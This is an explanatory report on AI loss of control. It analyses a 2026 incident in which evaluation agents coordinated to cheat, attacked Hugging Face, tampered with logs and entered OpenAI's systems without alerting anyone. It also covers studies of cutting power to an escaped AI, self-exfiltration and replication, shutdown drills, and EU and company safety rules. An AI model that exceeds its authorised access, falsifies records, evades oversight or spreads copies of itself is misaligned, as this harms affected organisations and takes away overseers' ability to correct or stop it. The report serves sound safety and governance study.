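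Shutting down the main coordinators would not have been enough to stop the attack. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and more computing budget left. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The remaining agents kept attacking Hugging Face for another day and a half.

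### How reassuring the outcome is

The agents stopped, and no source reports that they copied any model's weights or resisted being shut down. Their models ran on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could stop them with a command. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some of them decided to wait, and one told the others that its access no longer worked.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest of the group. One agreed to this with a very large budget left. Like Google DeepMind's findings on shutdown in the middle of a task, this counts against the idea that these models place a high value on their own survival. But an agent that gives up its own run to help hundreds of others cheat might be just as willing to help them avoid a shutdown.

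The incident did not test whether the agents would stop when told to, because nobody gave that instruction and waited to see the result. Nobody has reported that weights were copied, but the absence of such reports is weakest as evidence for 19 July, when the agents had their widest known access to OpenAI's systems. The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened on 19 July.

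OpenAI also deserves little credit for ending the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, but think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face then shut out the rest. OpenAI took its first deliberate step to stop the agents six days after the attack had ended.

No agent raised the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 agent records and found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but only three to six considered alerting a person. Some of those decided that this was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A developer could easily give agents a way to report problems, but it would be unwise to rely on agents to use it.

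In terms of the four steps to irrecoverable loss of control, the agents are not known to have resisted being stopped, and the stop command still covered their models. But people failed to notice in time, so one of the steps meant to protect against a hostile model had already failed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. The incident supports a claim that OpenAI could stop agents like these once it knew about them, but undermines any claim that it would have known within hours, or even days.

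### Harm before any decision to release

The evaluation itself caused the harm to Hugging Face, and the model mainly responsible was never going to be released, so even a perfect release decision would not have prevented the harm.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape their sandboxes during internal testing. These disclosures contributed to the uncertainty that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August. The UK institute's agents, however, did not have to escape to target real people, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the problem. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that their environment worked as designed but allowed them to do more than their testers had authorised.

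Good elicitation is part of what makes testing risky. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

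Removing the impossible tasks would be an easy improvement, but it would not make the models safe to use, because real work includes impossible tasks too and models have cheated in other evaluations when they had no permitted way to finish.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its usual safeguards and found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is encouraging about the products, but OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards out of the evaluation because they would have hidden some of the models' ability. Monitoring doesn't involve the same trade-off, since testers can watch a model use its full ability, provided that it doesn't hold back because it knows it is being watched.

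### What outsiders could check

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is unusually detailed, but it can't confirm most of the delays calculated here. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the warning signs in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The evidence on how long OpenAI took to notice the agents, decide to stop them and complete the stop therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

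The three investigators spent six days at the company. For the first two visits, they had records covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set, which the investigators estimate covers a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They also found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the records, and could not rule out larger ones they had missed.

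The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

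OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder for others to judge how much those instructions contributed.

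### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some model training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. It also reported that OpenAI did not present its new safeguards as a response to this incident alone. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, another unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling such risks.

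To notice problems sooner, OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. OpenAI says that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

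The new rule for deciding whether to pause an activity may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, provided it was rated severe enough. Meeting both 30-minute targets on 19 July would have stopped the agents about an hour and 40 minutes before they began reading OpenAI's secrets. The rule also means that some false alarms will interrupt legitimate work.

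OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It plans to specify who may order a pause and who must approve a restart. High-risk workloads will have no direct or indirect internet access. Researchers quoted in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

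Several of these changes were still in development when OpenAI described them in August. The plan sets time limits for notifying staff and for deciding, but none for finishing a shutdown, which took between four and ten days in July.

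## Whether people could shut down an escaped system: the Brown University study of cutting the power

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026, once it knew about them, because they ran on its own machines. If a model had a working copy in someone else's data centre, cloud companies, utilities, courts and governments would have to stop it. Pre-deployment tests measure the model, and sometimes its developer's safeguards, but not how quickly these organisations could act.

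Cutting the power is the most familiar last resort for stopping an escaped AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) at Brown University concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently do this both quickly and legally.

### Six ways to stop a system

Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six responses, because it is the costliest and the least precise.

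| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
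| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network links | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies have to act, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

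The last response matters only if the earlier ones fail. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause these failures itself, by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order a shutdown, so they could all happen at once even though that seems unlikely.

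The Brown University study bases its case for a power cut on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. It does not use a threat to civilisation because officials in that kind of emergency might disregard the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new credentials for itself, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The original developer has no control over the firm's version, and the firm sees nothing wrong because the agent feeds it false logs.

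This example needs an agent that can gain access to hundreds of organisations but can't quickly set itself up in any of them. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't relocate quickly, and they accept that cutting the power would probably not work on an agent that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order. An agent with access to so many organisations would stay where it was only if it couldn't reach its own weights, or if none of those organisations had hardware able to run them. A power cut is therefore most useful against a large model with well-protected weights. Tests of self-exfiltration help to show whether a model is in that position.

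### Why the servers might stay on

Anyone who wants to cut the power has to know which building the system is in. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it. Finding the system is one of five problems that Colgan and colleagues think could make a shutdown order fail.

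Backup power is another obstacle to cutting the power. The Brown University study cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. In July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, and 60 data centres drawing a total of 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators (Quartz, 2026). The grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. Cutting off many data centres at once could therefore endanger everyone else's electricity while leaving the servers on.

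Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 data centre projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to generate most of their own power on site. To stop a system in one of these, or in any building with working generators, someone has to make the operator turn the generators off. That is the fourth response on the list, so a power cut may depend on the operator's cooperation even when the lack of that cooperation is why the cut is needed.

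Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law doesn't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a computing facility that can harm people thousands of miles away. If companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and an agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled.

The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them for other purposes. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported on an October order that let a power distributor direct its largest customers to switch to their backup supplies. This could take a data centre off the grid but would leave its computers running. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected an emergency order that delayed the closure of a coal plant.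 According to Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, the judges thought the Energy Department was reading "emergency" too broadly. The ruling doesn't settle whether an escaped AI system would count as an emergency, but it would give a utility reason to seek legal advice before complying with an order to cut the power.

New laws could remove much of this uncertainty, but Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A "kill switch" bill from US Representative Ted Lieu illustrates the problem. The German broadcaster DW describes the switch as a set of technical steps an AI company would take to disable or slow down a rogue agent, but a company can take those steps only on machines it controls. An article on Lieu's office website also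 describes proposed reporting rules, which would give a federal department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Reports on that schedule would help people learn from an incident but would come much too late to help stop one that is spreading.

### When the weights are already out

The Brown study deals with a system in one place. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could lose all ability to restrain advanced AI, and regards the release or theft of a dangerous model's weights as almost impossible to reverse.

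One reason is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If running one copy takes eight chips, 10,000 chips used to train a model could run 1,250 copies. A government that watched only the huge training sites would miss most of the places where a copy could run.

Another reason is that nobody can prove that every copy is gone. During training, developers spread a model's weights across many chips and save many checkpoints. Even an honest developer may lose track of them, as OpenAI did for six days in July. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a small group has the weights, authorities might stop them from spreading further but could hardly confirm success. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights and a small, unmonitored cluster can run them, preventing their use may be effectively impossible.

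Most of those people would be running the model on purpose, which is different from a model defeating shutdown. But their copies would make a rogue one harder to find, because an escaped copy of a popular open-weight model would look much like the others. Investigators would have to identify it by what it did.

The files are also small enough to move quickly. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, that takes a little over two hours to transfer, so even a same-day court ruling could come too late.

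### What favours the people doing the stopping

The optimistic case is stronger than these difficulties might suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, because the operator of a known machine can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or turn it off. The operator needs no court order to do this, and the legal obstacles in the Brown study arise only when every company able to act has refused or failed.

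An escaped system also needs somewhere to run. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a hopeful scenario in which a rogue system has reached only a few data centres, which people can easily find and shut off. It also recommends strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, to make it harder for a system to earn money and rent computers. Every model in RepliBench's 2025 tests failed to get past such checks.

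Renting computers also leaves records, such as cloud bills, network traffic and payments. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes these traces as the most promising way to detect an escaped system, if investigators can get the data. Instead of stealing its weights, an agent could buy access to commercial models under a false name. Investigators would then have to look for odd patterns of use and spending, but once they found the agent, the companies selling it access could stop it by closing its accounts.

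These advantages are greatest against a large, closed model that needs a lot of hardware and has no human helpers. They are much weaker against a model that can run on household devices, as some could in Anthropic's simplified tests. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a pessimistic scenario in which copies are scattered across consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers, and says that finding them all could be effectively impossible.

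Cloud companies may still be able to limit how large an escaped system grows, because it leaves more records as it runs more copies and moves more money. People might therefore be able to contain a system that they can't remove. Containment would prevent a lot of harm, but it would not support a claim that people could shut the system down.

### Fighting a system that has spread

Gruetzemacher calls the best time to stop a capable system the self-exfiltration window, the short period when the system has begun to operate independently but hasn't yet set up spare copies, so it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. The Brown scenario, with its single data centre, is a long version of this window.

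Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest responses affect at most one facility. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the internet. The most severe class extends to power and production, and would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects the move beyond the mildest class to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many.

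The right response also depends on whether an AI system is resisting. For accidents, such as AI systems that drive one another into a runaway loop, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. These breakers should disconnect the system if they fail. A hostile system calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity, and people should keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Dormant copies would make that hard to verify. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a small program reads the news and restarts the system when governments relax their restrictions.

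Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for RAND, assesses three extreme measures against a system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. It therefore deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a pulse above 75% of peak strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would still weaken the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding. The pulse could also destroy the power grid and communications that people would need to keep fighting,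 and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but the network has so many redundant routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work. It would also disrupt essential services. The third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These don't exist yet, might not beat a sophisticated opponent, and could themselves get out of control.

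Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread globally. Nobody can test this conclusion directly, but it is consistent with Barnett's and Gruetzemacher's. All three analyses imply that people have a much better chance of shutting a system down before it is running in several places than afterwards, which makes the speed of the first response unusually important.

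### The same test score at different response speeds

Suppose a model keeps trying to install a copy of itself outside its developer's control, and each attempt takes an hour. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds before people stop the model depends on the response time as well as the test score:

| Success rate per attempt | Stopped after 1 hour | After 5 hours | After 24 hours | After a week |
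|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 21% | 82% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts is more likely to get a copy out in a day than a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts is in five hours. If a developer reported only the success rates, the first model would look four times safer.

Shortening the response time can also be easier than lowering the model's success rate. With the 5% model, cutting the response from a day to an hour lowers the risk from 71% to 5%. With a day-long response, getting the same risk would require a model with a success rate of about 0.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 1,400 independent attempts without a success.

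When one attempt by a model fails, its other attempts are more likely to fail too, so the right-hand columns are probably too high. They could instead be too low if the model learns from its failures. Either way, a low score is much less reassuring when nobody knows how long the response would take.

Delay does more harm once there is a copy outside. If the number of copies doubles every two days and nobody removes any, one copy would become about 11 by the end of a week-long legal process and about 33,000 by the end of a 30-day one.

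### What a shutdown drill would measure

RAND recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. A drill would show whether they had done so, but the exercises held so far have mainly been discussions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. The participants acted as a committee of senior national security officials and recommended a response to the president. Such discussions can reveal disagreements and gaps in authority, but the participants did not have to find a copy of an agent or turn off a machine.

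A fuller drill could use dummy copies, harmless programs that imitate the computing load and network traffic of an escaped model. The organisers would place them with several cooperating cloud companies and data centres without telling the staff who have to find them. They could then measure each part of the response:

| Part of the response | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from a dummy's first activity until a person recognises the problem |
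| Locating | Share of the dummies found, and time to find the last one |
| Deciding | Time until someone with authority orders the stop |
| Carrying it out | Time until the last dummy stops, including any on backup power |
| Cleaning up | Time to remove the accounts and code that the dummies left behind |
| Side effects | Legitimate services that the shutdown interrupts |

OpenAI's agents left accounts and messages behind in July, which is a reason to measure the clean-up separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that taking down a scheming coding agent should include tracing everything it has contributed since its last clean state and withholding that work until someone has rechecked it.

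Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. The decision to shut down would then take almost no time, so the drill would mainly need to check whether the procedure reaches every copy of the system and how much ordinary work it stops by mistake.

The legal process for cutting the power needs its own rehearsal. A government could ask a utility, a data centre operator and a judge to work through a mock order, and time how long they take to establish who may sign it and whether it covers the generators. Cutting the power at one willing data centre would show how long its servers stay on.

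In a real incident, nobody would know how many copies to look for. Two search teams working separately could estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the likely total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of hiding place. In a drill, the organisers know the true number, so they can measure the estimate's error.

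Drills are expensive, so there will never be many of them. Even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The times measured in drills are more informative than the pass rate, because a developer can compare them with how fast its model completes the steps of replication in tests. Drill times would probably be shorter than those in a real escape, since dummy copies don't move when someone starts looking for them.

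## The European duty to assess loss of control, and a review of the evidence for it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models create, and a code of practice explains one way to do this. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code voluntary but accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they have met the same duty.

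The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that the loss need not be irreversible, which makes this definition broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. It could cover an agent that escaped and that people caught a week later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) objects that neither the Code nor California's law defines the term completely enough for consistent oversight. For example, the Code doesn't specify whether people can "reliably" shut down a model if it takes them four days, as it did at OpenAI in July.

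### What the Code requires

Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The developer first works out scenarios in which people might lose control of the model, then tests its capabilities, its propensities and the effect of the tools and access it will have. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The Code lists self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources of risk, but it names no particular test for either and sets no pass mark.

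It is more specific about how well developers must test:

- Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability and limit the risk of sandbagging. They must give the model tools like those it will have in use.
- They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.
- Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer searches and can't find any, or the model is similar to one already assessed as safe and no riskier.
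- The results must be accurate within the test, reproducible, and a fair guide to what the model does outside the test.

The rule on elicitation suits misuse better than loss of control. It requires testers to at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which gives little guidance when the concern is that the model might act on its own.

After testing, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must use measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add propensities to the definition but can't use them alone. A developer therefore can't meet the Code just by showing that its model never resisted shutdown. It also needs a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar assessments in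 the past. Past accuracy should count for a lot, because Anthropic raised its risk rating in August without any change in the models it had already rated.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. A developer that proceeds must send the EU's AI Office a report giving a detailed justification, the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview named no result that would lead the company to restrict a model. A justification that met this part of the Code would at least have to name the results that would undermine it.

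The developer must also update the report if a serious incident involves its model or a similar one, or if new developments undermine the external validity of its tests. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing the Code itself at regular intervals, such as every two years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in two years, so it makes sense that the Code calls for "state of the art" tests rather than naming specific ones.

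Two of the security rules are directly relevant to shutdown. Developers must keep a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, which should make it harder to overlook a checkpoint, as OpenAI did. They must also treat the model as a possible insider threat that might steal its own weights. If a model did so, the developer would have to report it within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. The nine days in which OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face would therefore not have counted towards such a deadline.

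### Whether a bad result can block a release

The Code's rule against proceeding is strong, but the developer draws up the tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable. A replication or shutdown result can therefore block a release, but the Code doesn't specify how bad the result has to be. The developer need only send its report to the AI Office by the time of release, and if it is acting in good faith, it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends the main justification first.

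California's SB 53 requires less than the European duty. The governor signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, titled the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Such risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The law sets no test result that would stop a release, so a bad result stops one only if the developer's own framework requires it.

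SB 53 also requires developers to report loss of control if it causes injury or major property damage. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A stolen copy of a model that sat idle on a server would not meet the injury or damage condition, though it might count as a model deliberately evading safeguards, which developers must also report. The EU Code requires developers to report theft of the weights even if it causes no harm. This is more useful for shutdown because a copy is easiest to remove before it has done any harm.

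OpenAI's April 2025 policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had put self-replication and preventing shutdown in a separate group of "research" categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these are risks that OpenAI thinks it does not yet understand or cannot yet test well enough. Under this policy, a test showing that a model can replicate itself would therefore not block a release on its own, although the hacking skill behind that result might.

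Even the thresholds in the tracked categories are not absolute. Fortune (2025) reported that under the same update, OpenAI might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached the critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI has since begun rewriting the policy.

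The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies the company's approach to its legal obligations. It has tiers for loss of control and a step for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A replication result could therefore block a release if it put the model in a tier whose risk OpenAI did not accept. An outsider who read only the better-known *Preparedness Framework* would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no such rule.

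Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed commitments to stop. The Next Web reported in November that critics faulted the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause when it issued version 3.0 in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for safety work, and rules for risk reports and their outside review. A bad replication or shutdown result would count against a model in a risk report but would not automatically stop its release.

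GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* found the risk reports valuable, though still largely self-reported, and preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the company's judgment at the time of release more important. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July, so anyone checking whether it followed its rules needs to know which version was in force.

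Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework commits the company to assess abilities that could help a model undermine human control. That commitment does not by itself require the company to withhold a model that has those abilities. The Code, which Google has signed, imposes a clearer obligation.

| Rules | Can a replication or shutdown result block a release? |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria |
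| SB 53 | Only through the developer's own framework |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not by itself, but a related result on hacking or self-improvement could |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, if OpenAI does not accept the risk of the tier the model reaches |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Not automatically |
| Google DeepMind's framework | It commits the company to assess the ability, and the Code adds the duty not to proceed |

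Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so its rule applies to the models they sell in Europe, whatever their voluntary policies allow. How much protection the rule gives depends on whether the AI Office can tell a good justification from a bad one.

### Grading the evidence

A review from October 2026 gives regulators some idea of how good the published evidence is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. For each one, the team asked three questions:

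- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the property it claims to measure? A test of self-preservation has low construct validity if the model resists shutdown only because its instructions are unclear.
- **Content validity:** does the test cover all the important parts of the property? A replication test that leaves out obtaining computers covers only part of autonomous replication.
- **External validity:** do the results hold outside the test? A model that can break into a deliberately weakened computer may fail against a real company's defences.

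Three of the authors answered each question separately, choosing "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A fixed rule then turned the three answers into a verdict on the study. If any answer was "insufficient", the study's evidence was "speculative". If at least two answers were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", the property was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the evidence was for or against it. Otherwise, the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

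A second rule combined the studies of each property into one verdict, which followed the stronger or more common direction of the evidence. If weak evidence pointed both ways in roughly equal amounts, however, the property was rated "speculative". Uuk and colleagues also worked out which verdicts stricter or more generous raters might have reached.

| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
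|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that happened to fit the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
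| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

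Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They do not combine the eight verdicts into an overall estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

External validity was the most consistent weakness. The majority vote on it was "caution" for 24 of the 25 assessments and "insufficient" for the other. Only two of the 75 individual votes were "reasonable".

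A study can still receive the strongest verdict without good external validity, because the rule requires only two "reasonable" answers out of three. This happened once, to a study by Phuong and colleagues (2025) that found models did badly on tests of situational awareness. It got "reasonable" for construct and content validity but only "caution" for external validity, and its verdict was "highly implausible". The rule seems too lenient for a decision about release, since the developer needs to know what a model will do outside the test.

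### How two replication studies became "speculative"

The verdict on replication comes from RepliBench, which scores the component skills separately, and the 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which tested copying as a whole. The three raters voted as follows:

| | RepliBench | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Reasonable, reasonable, caution | Reasonable, reasonable, reasonable |
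| Content validity | Caution, insufficient, caution | Caution, insufficient, caution |
| External validity | Caution, caution, caution | Caution, caution, caution |
| Direction of the evidence | Against | For |
| Verdict on the study | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

RepliBench got "reasonable" for construct validity, by two votes to one, and "caution" on the other two criteria. Its evidence counted as weak because it had only one "reasonable" and no "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues judged it to be evidence against replication because models fell short on the component tasks. Pan and colleagues' study got the same three grades but was counted as evidence for replication. With one weak piece of evidence on each side, the property was classed as speculative.

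The scoring guide's example of "insufficient" content validity is a test of autonomous replication that uses isolated subtasks without joining them together. This describes RepliBench fairly well, yet two of the three raters gave it "caution". If one of those two had rated it "insufficient", as the example suggests, RepliBench would have been classed as speculative, and the overall verdict on replication would have changed to "weakly plausible".

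The studies also conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues gave their agents access to the target device, while RepliBench included tasks with realistic security and identity checks. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary, but their rule counts each study as pointing in a single direction, so two compatible results cancel out. RepliBench's own results were mixed, since the best model did well on most task families.

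A regulator judging whether people could shut a model down would learn much more from asking which steps of replication each study tested than from the word "speculative". The 2025 evidence suggested that some models could install a copy of themselves on a machine they were allowed to use, but struggled to get past good defences.

### How much weight the verdicts can bear

The verdicts grade the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely. A danger that nobody had studied well would get a weak verdict even if it were certain. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. People might still be able to switch off a system they couldn't predict, so even a much stronger verdict would not show whether shutdown would work.

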